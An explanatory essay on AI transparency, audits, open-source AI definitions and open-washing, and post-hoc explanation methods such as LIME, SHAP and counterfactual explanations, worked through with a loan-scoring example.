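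| Training code and settings | How the company adjusted the weights | Why training settled on these weights |
| Weights | The exact calculation for any input | What patterns the calculation depends on |
| Test results | How often the model failed on the tested cases | How it will do on other cases |
| Records of a run | The input, software and machine behind an output | Why the model turned that input into that output |

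Complete disclosure would put a reader in the same position as the company's own developers, who often cannot explain a given output. That would still be a large improvement for an auditor or a rival, and it might expose bad data or careless testing. But the system would be just as complex once it was no longer secret. Even if another AI system could make sense of the weights, the understanding would come from its analysis, which disclosure would only have made possible.

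### When disclosure is already an explanation

Now suppose that another lender decides on loans with the following list, taking the first line that applies:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. If debts exceed half of annual income, refuse.
3. If annual income is above 40,000, approve.
4. If the applicant has had the same job for two years, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

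Someone who has missed no payments, earns 30,000 and owes 18,000 can see that line 2 led to the refusal. They can also see that with debts of 15,000 or less, the decision would depend on how long they had been in their job. Anyone with the list can work out the reason for the outcome, so the lender doesn't need a separate method to explain it.

Computers can learn rule lists like this from data. De Laat describes a method that Letham, Rudin and colleagues used to build a model that predicts strokes. Before training, the user sets the preferred number of rules and the preferred number of conditions per rule. Rudin argues for using inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Disclosing a short list leaves some questions unanswered, such as why the debt limit is half of income rather than a third. To answer those, the lender would have to disclose its data and the reasons for its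 choices. Disclosure would also help much less if the list had 5,000 rules.

### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the assumption made so far, that people who can see more of a system are better able to control it. They trace this assumption to Enlightenment hopes of making society governable by making it visible, and set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal.

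Disclosing how a system works does not always help people understand it. People often learn how a complicated thing works by interacting with it, and designers of educational construction kits deliberately hide some mechanisms so that children can experiment with others. Even experts may not be helped by looking inside a system. When Google's photo app attached a racist label to pictures of Black people, engineers with total access to the system could not say precisely where the problem was. Code and data also show a system as it was at one moment, so they soon become outdated if the system keeps learning.

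Even a well-understood disclosure may change nothing if the people who receive it have no power. Ananny and Crawford note that publicity works by shaming, so it fails against those who cannot be shamed, and that the data broker industry has so far withstood demands for transparency. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret information and compare systems, as if they were perfectly informed consumers. There is also little evidence that it reliably builds trust. Those who hold the information may themselves distrust the people who would receive it. Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish his submarine designs because he expected people to use them for murder.

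Their remaining objections concern the effects of disclosure itself. It can expose vulnerable people, which is why the Underground Railroad, which helped enslaved people escape in the United States, depended on secrecy. An organisation can hide a damaging record by releasing it among hundreds of reams of harmless documents, and professionals can make a show of openness while protecting their exclusive authority. Talk of transparency can also suggest a false choice between hiding everything and publishing everything. Edward Snowden, for example, let trusted journalists decide which surveillance documents the public should see.

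Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it, at the people, institutions, data and software that together produce its effects. For a lender's model, this would mean asking who chose the passing score, whether clerks can overrule the model and what happens when an applicant appeals.

Their argument rests on examples and theory, so it shows that disclosure can fail in these ways but not how often it does. Several of the limits are also objections to bad disclosure. The reams of paper would fail Hayes and colleagues' test, because the information is not accessible to anyone in a useful form. Looking across a system also takes information, because outsiders cannot learn how often clerks overrule the score unless someone discloses it. The objection about power is harder to answer, because an applicant may understand the five rules, think line 4 is unfair to people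 with seasonal work, and still have no way to get it changed.

Larsson and Heintz suggest that people expect so much of transparency partly because everyday speech uses seeing to mean knowing. The word "transparency" therefore makes disclosure sound like understanding, and "black box" makes a lack of disclosure sound sinister. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, add that calls for the public to become better informed about AI can shift the job of scrutinizing it from institutions to individual users.

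### Reasons to withhold information

Disclosing how a system works can help people game it. A loan applicant who knows that a lender's rules count debt against them could pay some off, which makes repayment of the loan more likely, or could move it into a relative's name for a week without becoming any more likely to repay. Lipton gives a real example from credit scoring, where people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Their scores rise although their ability to repay has not changed, which may make the scores worse at predicting who will repay.

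De Laat shows that this objection applies to some systems and not others. If a hotel's ranking depends on clean rooms, publishing that fact encourages hotels to clean their rooms, which is what guests want. But many predictive models rely on proxies, which tend to accompany the thing being predicted but are not part of it. If a tax authority treats large gifts to charity as a sign of evasion, evaders who learn this can stop giving and continue to evade tax. Some proxies, such as age, are difficult or impossible to manipulate, so the case for secrecy is weaker for a model that uses only those.

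Privacy is a reason to withhold training data, especially since data brokers would want to collect it, but people could still be allowed to inspect their own records. Security is a larger concern for the companies that build the most capable models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. For example, a full account of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them.

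Companies also want to protect trade secrets. De Laat replies that firms can prosper while sharing their software, as open-source businesses have done, but concedes that few accept this. The concern about trade secrets also applies to public services, because tax offices and border agencies often buy their software from private firms.

Another reason for secrecy that De Laat discusses is that publishing a model that uses race or religion as a proxy could stigmatise the people concerned. This seems the weakest reason, since secrecy would also keep them from finding out about the practice and objecting to it. De Laat also considers changing the model, which would deal with the cause.

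### Disclosure to an auditor

Most of these reasons are objections to public disclosure. De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should normally have full transparency, while people affected by a decision should be entitled to an explanation of it. An auditor bound to secrecy can examine a lender's proxies without showing applicants how to game them, and study its data and software without passing them to brokers or competitors.

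Brundage and colleagues propose a detailed version for leading AI companies. Auditors would examine the inside of models, training processes, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and would interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would then publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal, but similar arrangements have long existed for financial accounts.

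Some AI companies already do a limited form of this. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged the redactions justified on balance. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers can't check such a statement, but they learn more from it than from the redactions alone.

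Audits depend on the auditor being independent, but companies currently have a lot of control over them. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays the auditor. An external review may not happen unless someone requests it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

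Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Today's best audits reach only the lowest level, at which auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them. Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes the system.

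Confidential access doesn't simplify the model either, so an auditor who receives 100 billion weights has to rely on tests and other methods of analysis. The five-line rule list takes a minute to read, which leaves the rest of the visit for checking whether the lender follows it.

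## Openness: releasing a system's parts to the public

Openness means letting people, normally anyone who wants to, reuse, change and share parts of a system. An auditor who reads a lender's files under a confidentiality agreement can't do any of these things with them. Developers can release some parts and keep others, so calling a model "open" means little until they specify which parts they have released.

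### The parts of a release

The weights let people run a model on their own machines without sending their data to the developer. People can also examine what happens inside the model or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). All of this requires inference code, the software that loads the weights and turns an input into an output.

Training code shows how the developer prepared the data and adjusted the weights. Someone with enough computing power can use it to repeat the training or change a step. If they have the training data too, they can search it for errors, remove a bad batch of records and train a new model on the rest. A detailed description of the data is less useful, but it could still help another lender collect similar records.

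Documentation explains what the files are and how the developer built and tested the model. The licence sets out what people may legally do with the other released parts.

| Part | What it lets an outsider do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, fine-tune and examine the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Turn the weights into a working model | No | Usually | Yes |
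| Training code | Repeat or change the training | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Training data | See what the model learned from, and retrain it | No | Rarely | Yes, or a detailed description of any data the developer cannot share |
| Documentation | Find out how the developer built and tested the model | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Licence | Use, change and share the parts legally | Covers use of the service only | Varies | Allows all three |

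People use a closed model through a website or an API, which lets their own software send it requests, so they depend on the developer to keep it available. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's davinci text models, which research teams relied on. OpenAI retired the models, putting the reproducibility of a lot of scientific work at risk.

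An open-weight release removes that dependence, since nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded, but it may reveal very little about how the developer made the model. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, calls open weights progress but says such a release is "open distribution" and "not an open model."

A fully open release includes all of a system's parts. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the weights of its OLMo family of language models along with the training data, code, training pipelines and documentation.

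### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. Its older definition for software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. It was unclear what that form would be for a trained model, because changing one weight by hand is rarely a sensible way to change its behaviour.

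Under the new definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", the Initiative's term for enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This detail includes where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and lists of the data that others can download or buy.

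The same requirements apply to a model or a set of weights on its own. A company that releases only weights therefore can't call them "open source weights" under the definition, no matter how permissive the licence is.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models while the Initiative was developing it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Others, including the BLOOM model from the BigScience research project, would probably have passed with different legal terms. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications.

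### Whether to require the data

The definition does not require developers to release all their training data, which has been its most disputed feature. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, the Initiative sorts data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find public data, which people can inspect while it stays online, and obtainable data, which may cost money. They must describe data they can't share in enough detail that, in the case of patient records, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. These answers go a little further than the definition itself, which requires a list of the publicly available data but not a copy.

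The Initiative made the exception because it wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine. Developers may also have a legal right to train on data that they have no right to redistribute, and All Things Open cites the European Union's text and data mining exceptions for copyrighted material as an example. The Initiative expects that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. It also rejects comparing training data to source code, since developers do not necessarily go back to the data to change a trained model. Its volunteers judged that the training and data-processing code mattered more for making changes.

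Critics replied on the Initiative's forum, in a thread called *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) summarise the positions of two software freedom groups. The Free Software Foundation would call an application as a whole nonfree if its developer withheld personal medical data, but accepts that using the application could be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available training data, and thought a reasonable answer would take at least a decade.

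The slides also report the opposite complaint, that the definition is too strict. None of the top commercial releases met it, and developers had made thousands of new models from Llama's weights without Meta's training code. The Llama example is a problem for a Linux Foundation report's comparison of publishing weights alone to publishing a compiled program. Compiled programs are very hard for people to read or alter. Weights are at least as hard to read, but fine-tuning makes them much easier to alter.

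Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone wants to modify a model or study it. A lender can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own records without knowing what was in the original data. But someone who wants to know why a model gives low scores to seasonal workers has to find out how many of them were in the training records and how many repaid. The lender's description of the data might include these numbers, but an outsider could not check them. The Initiative accepts that training data is important for studying models, but it considers its exception justified even though it makes such study harder.

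### Open-washing

A company can release only a model's weights, call the model open source and benefit from the reputation of open-source software. Critics call this open-washing. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes open-washing as an attempt to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers by marketing a system as open while withholding components that people need to scrutinise or reuse it.

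Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare the label "open source" in AI to "fair trade" in coffee. Fair trade began as a grassroots movement to get farmers better terms, but by their account, companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé then adopted the label for marketing and weakened its standards. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected similar pressure on the term "open source", partly because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. They also describe a habit of "release by blogpost", in which a company announces an open model with tables of test scores but without peer review or much technical documentation.

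They first tried to measure the problem systematically in *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of alternatives to OpenAI's chatbot. Their 2024 survey covered 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers described them as open. The researchers rated each system open, partial or closed on 14 dimensions, including training data, code, documentation, licence and means of access. An open rating earned one point and a partial rating half a point.

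Models called open source could differ greatly in what their developers released. BigScience released BloomZ with the code for training, fine-tuning and running it, detailed documentation of its data, and several peer-reviewed papers, including one that estimates its carbon footprint. Meta also called Llama 2 open source, but the only code it released was scripts for running the model, and people had to request access to the weights. Meta described the training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", and did not disclose the human comparisons it had used for fine-tuning.

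The developers of roughly the bottom third of the text generators released the weights and little or nothing else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were in the lower ranks, while OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat were at the top. The number of text generators that counted as open depended heavily on the criterion. Almost half would qualify if available weights were enough, but only a handful would if the developer also had to be open about how it had trained the model to follow instructions.

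The totals are rougher than these findings because every dimension has the same weight. Offering the model as an installable software package counts as much as releasing the training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and say that other weightings are possible. They recommend looking at the separate ratings, and argued on the Initiative's forum that a yes-or-no definition gives lobbyists a single target.

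The separate ratings also help explain why a model can do well in the survey but fail to meet the Initiative's definition. BloomZ's weights come with a licence that restricts harmful uses, whereas the Initiative requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The restriction might hardly affect someone who wants to study BloomZ, but a company that wants to build a product on it would have to take it into account.

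### Open models in 2026

Open weights are now common among the most widely used models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. Other parts of a system are much harder to get. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

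At least one developer does release everything. The introduction to the same report praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing a national model's weights, data and training code. But the finding suggests that the best-known models are seldom the most open.

A permissive licence isn't enough to make a system open either. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have licences it has approved, but adds that this doesn't show that they meet its definition of open source AI. A licence gives people rights over the files they have, which don't include the missing data recipe.

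Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) have turned their survey into the European Open Source AI Index, which records 15 features of each model. Its list of August 2026 appears to run from the most open to the least. YuLan-Mini (Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, China), Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative), BLOOMZ and OLMo 3 are at the top, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen are near the bottom. The last entry is Proton's assistant Lumo, which had already been described on the index's website as the least open "open" AI assistant.

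### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded AI companies on what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and the company's policies. Releasing the model's weights earns only one point directly.

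The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for six more: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. To do this, they searched public documents and ran an AI agent. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company but missed things the researchers had found on an average of eight. Some of its finds were irrelevant, so the team reviewed all of them. Two people then scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

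The final mean score in 2025 was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. (The paper's abstract gives the 2025 mean as 40, and the Index's website gives it as 41.) IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their data, averaging 15% on a group of five indicators covering matters such as its size, languages and availability to outsiders. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to demonstrate its model's abilities.

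Transparency probably did decline, but by less than the fall from 58 suggests, because both the indicators and the set of companies changed. Fifty-five indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and some of the revised ones were deliberately stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also gives low scores to all four newcomers. The nine companies that returned from 2024 averaged about 49, but seven of them still scored lower than before. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and some companies had stopped disclosing information they once disclosed.

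DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their models' weights. Meta, the other big open-weight developer, was also in the bottom half. The five open-weight developers still averaged about 50 points, against 35 for the eight closed ones, but most of that gap is due to IBM. The other four averaged about 39. Writer, which did not release the weights of its main model, came second overall with 72.

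Some of this follows from what the Index covers. DeepSeek earned a fair number of points for describing the computing power it had used, but none in most of the categories about how people use its models and how it monitors them. A company can publish excellent files without disclosing its whistleblower policy. The reverse is also possible. IBM got full marks for its disclosures about training data and was the only one of the 13 companies to release code with which others could train and run its model. Yet its newer Granite 4.0 is in the lower half of the European list, a few places below DeepSeek's R1. The two lists cover different versions of IBM's model and use different criteria. The Transparency Index gives credit for describing data or letting a third party see it, which is much less open than letting everyone download it.

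Cost also limits what people can do with an open release. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model, which is small by current standards, cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final round of basic training. A university group might be unable to afford to repeat that training even if it had all of IBM's files and permission to use them.

### What openness adds to explanation

People can download a model without being able to find out how its developer made it. *'Open-Washing' Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser, 2026) discusses Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, two days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The Kimi app refused to answer when Jasser asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. When Jasser asked for an educational app about major protests in history, the result covered England, India, the Arab Spring and Black Lives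 Matter but nothing in China. These were single tests, but they help work out what each released part could explain.

With only the app, nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether the refusal comes from the model or from a filter the company placed around it. With the weights, people can run the model without the app and see whether it still refuses. They can also fine-tune it to stop refusing and test what it has learned. But if it has learned nothing about the protests, people can't tell from the weights whether the events were missing from the original data or someone removed them. For that, they need the data and a record of how Moonshot filtered it, which Jasser expected to stay closed.

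Jasser concludes that inspecting a model's weights can never reveal a worldview that comes from curated data. That goes too far, since a historian could find many of the gaps in that worldview by questioning the model, though not establish how they arose. Landay similarly argues that without the training data, researchers can't study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions.

A fully open model can remain unexplained, since releasing billions of weights doesn't make them understandable. If OLMo gives a strange answer, a person could search the training data for similar text and might find a likely source. They would still have to work out how training on that text affected the weights and how the weights produced the answer.

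Openness helps explain AI systems mainly by letting more people try to explain them. Outsiders can test a closed model by changing its inputs, but they can study its internals only if they have the weights or the developer grants them special access. Most research on internals by people outside the large AI companies therefore has to use open-weight models, and its findings may not apply to closed ones. Open weights also let others check a developer's published explanation by running the same analysis on the same model.

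Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use them to find out when a model acquired a particular behaviour and, if they have the training data in its original order, which data it had just been trained on. The Open Source Initiative lists checkpoints as "nice to have" and does not require them.

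## Explainability: accounting for an output without reading the whole model

A developer who has every file of a large model may still be unable to give a reason for one of its outputs. Post-hoc explanation is an attempt to find a reason without reading the weights. Someone applies a separate method to the finished model, usually by changing the input and recording how the output changes, and then summarises the results in a form that people can follow. (A language model can also write an account of its own answer, but no separate method is involved.)

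Suppose the lender's developer wants to explain the score of 35. The developer runs the model four times, entering either the applicant's figures or those of an average applicant.

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 60 | Approve |
| Applicant's | Average | 50 | Approve |
| Average | Applicant's | 55 | Approve |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 35 | Refuse |

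The applicant's income alone lowers the score by 10 points, and the debt alone lowers it by 5. Together they lower it by 25. The extra 10 points come from an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the other. A formula with one fixed weight for income and another for debt would have given the applicant 45, so this model must be something more complicated, such as a network.

### A simple substitute for the model

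Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply around one input, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. LIME makes use of this as follows:

1. Describe the input in components that people understand, such as the words in an email or patches of an image, even if the model itself uses something less readable.
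2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing or replacing some of the components.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, counting errors on the closest copies most heavily.
6. Report the simple model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

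*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *f* is the original model and *π* is the weighting by closeness. *L* is the weighted error of *g* as an imitation of *f*, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. In practice, *g* is usually a linear model with a limited number of components.

With only two inputs, the four runs in the table include every possible copy. Suppose each input that differs from the applicant's halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting linear model then starts at 64.4 and subtracts 16.7 for the applicant's income and 11.7 for the debt. It gives the applicant about 36, not 35, because no linear model can match all four scores.

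Ribeiro and colleagues showed that this kind of explanation can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test cases. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody would have learned this from the accuracy figure, and the classifier would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

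They also noted two limits. The components may be unable to express the real reason. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", the explanation can only highlight patches. And if the model is very irregular even close to the input, no linear substitute will be faithful to it. A large error *L* is some indication of this, and they suggested showing *L* to users.

### Dividing the gap between the inputs

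Another approach is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based their version, SHAP, on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

The calculation starts from the average applicant, who scores 60, and replaces the average figures one at a time with those of the applicant being scored. The effect of each replacement depends on the order, so the method averages that effect over every possible order.

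| Order of replacement | Effect of income | Effect of debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50 − 60 = −10 | 35 − 50 = −15 | −25 |
| Debt, then income | 35 − 55 = −20 | 55 − 60 = −5 | −25 |
| Average | −15 | −10 | −25 |

The Shapley shares are −15 for income and −10 for debt, and they add up to the 25-point gap between this applicant and the average one. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

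*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in that set. *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest do not. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations, so software normally estimates the shares from a sample of them.

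Lundberg and Lee gave a mathematical reason to prefer the Shapley shares by proving that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties: the shares add up exactly to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee these properties, which is why the substitute above missed the applicant's score by a point. If the developer requires the substitute to match the scores of 60 and 35 exactly, the best fit becomes −15 and −10, the same as the Shapley shares.

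The proof assumes a definition of what it means for an input to be absent. The loan calculation replaces each absent input with its average. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the expected score given only the inputs in *S*, and treat using averages as an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent and the model is linear. For the lender's network, the score of an average applicant may not equal the average score of all applicants. Defining absence differently could give different shares.

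### Finding a change that would have reversed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation can help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it or get a better result next time without describing the system's internal logic. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to a score and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same.

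Either of two simple changes would have given the loan applicant a high enough score. With an average debt and the same income, the score would have been 50. With an average income and the same debt, it would have been 55.

A computer can search for counterfactuals by reversing the usual roles in training. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example. It looks for a new input *x*′ that minimises

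*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is large when the score *f*(*x*′) is far from the target *y*′, and *d* is the distance between the new input, *x*′, and the original, *x*. The software repeats the search with larger values of *λ* until the score is close enough to the target. For *d*, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies, and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two variables.

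The choice of distance makes a big difference. In a test on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, the search proposed impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4 when it used a cruder distance. With the recommended distance, it produced short statements, for example that an exam score of 34 would have given one student an average prediction. For both of the Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs a decision depends on.

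Even this small network had 941 weights, and none of them appeared in the explanations. The recipient never has to examine the model, but the lender's software uses the weights to carry out the search.

A counterfactual may also be poor advice. An applicant who changes careers to earn more might alter other inputs, such as years in the same job. The lender might also replace the model before the applicant returns.

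### How explanation differs from disclosure

The Shapley shares and the counterfactuals are both true accounts of the same refusal, but an applicant could draw different conclusions from them. An average debt would raise the applicant's score from 35 to 50, but someone who saw a Shapley share of −10 for debt might expect a rise only to 45, which would still mean a refusal. The figures differ because the Shapley share averages the effect of debt at two levels of income, only one of which is the applicant's.

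| Explanation | Question it answers | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score behave around this applicant? | Income lowers it by about 17 points and debt by about 12 |
| Shapley values | How do the inputs share the gap between this applicant and the average one? | Income −15, debt −10 |
| Counterfactual | What would have led to approval? | An average debt alone, or an average income alone |

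All three answers come from the same four runs. None of them reveals any of the model's weights, because countless networks with different weights could produce the same four scores.

To explain an output, someone has to start with a question and select the evidence relevant to it, whereas an organisation that discloses a file provides the same material whatever the reader wants to know. In Zhong's description, an analyst interprets evidence from the data, the model and the output, then selects some of it and presents it to a recipient. The recipient interprets the presentation using different background knowledge, and may not understand it as the analyst intended.

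The right selection depends on the audience. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that specialists may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), while other people may prefer a short list of weighted features. The loan applicant can use a counterfactual directly. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs more, because counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

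Choosing what to include in an explanation also gives the explainer some power. If the lender had a reason not to discuss how it treats debt, it could give the applicant only the counterfactual about income, which is true. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which would make this kind of omission harder, though someone still has to choose them.

### Explaining a model that stays secret

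A company can explain its decisions without giving up its trade secrets, because an explanation need not include the model. Wachter and colleagues considered this one of the main advantages of counterfactual explanations, as long as there was a reasonable limit on how many the company had to provide.

Later work has shown that this limit matters, because somebody who collects enough counterfactuals can work out where the boundary between approval and refusal runs. Each counterfactual reveals a point on the other side of it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes an attack on a model trained on Adult, a standard dataset about income. With 1,000 queries, the attackers built a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Offering several varied counterfactuals per person, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, makes such copying easier. *From Counterfactuals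 to Trees* (2025) demonstrates efficient attacks on decision trees and collections of trees, and mentions credit decisions as an application where people would want counterfactuals. A lender might therefore be at risk from a competitor who submits a thousand invented applications, though not from a single applicant who receives one explanation.

Secrecy also makes it hard for the applicant to know whether an explanation is honest. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, note that a bank could make decisions with one model and explain them with another, or adjust the explanation method's settings until a discriminatory decision looked harmless. In their cryptographic solution, the bank first publishes a commitment, which ties it to specific weights without revealing them. With each decision it then sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify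 a statement about secret data without learning anything else about the data. The bank and the applicant each supply a random number used to select the altered copies of the application, so the bank can't pick convenient ones.

In tests on fairly simple networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took up to a minute and a half and checking it took 0.12 seconds, which would be practical for a loan decision. The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the model it had committed to, but not that LIME explained that model well.

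### When methods disagree

By the early 2020s, practitioners often ran several explanation methods on the same output and got different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal differ on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

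The interviewees wanted different methods to agree on the most important features, their order and the direction of their effects, but mostly did not expect the numbers to match. Krishna and colleagues defined measures of these kinds of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top *k* features that two explanations share. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign or both.

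They compared six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP. The other four use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with small changes in each input. One test used a network trained on data from COMPAS, the criminal risk score. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated in multiple cases, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement looked better, but the network had only seven inputs, and any two lists of five from seven must share at least three.

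Disagreement was worse on a model that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On image models, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate online study, practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

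*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities, so there was no reason to expect the same answer. For instance, someone could measure an input's importance by how much the score recovers when only that input returns to the average. This would give −20 for income and −15 for debt, compared with Shapley shares of −15 and −10. Neither calculation is wrong, but the recovery method counts the whole 10-point interaction toward each input, while the Shapley method splits it equally between them.

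*GRANITE* (2026) treats interactions as one of two main sources of disagreement. The other is correlation between inputs, because methods differ in whether they account for, say, the tendency of people with high incomes to have larger debts. It divides the possible inputs into regions where these effects are small and explains each region separately. The lender might have one explanation for applicants with ordinary debts, where a low income subtracts 10 points, and another for applicants with large debts, where it subtracts 20.

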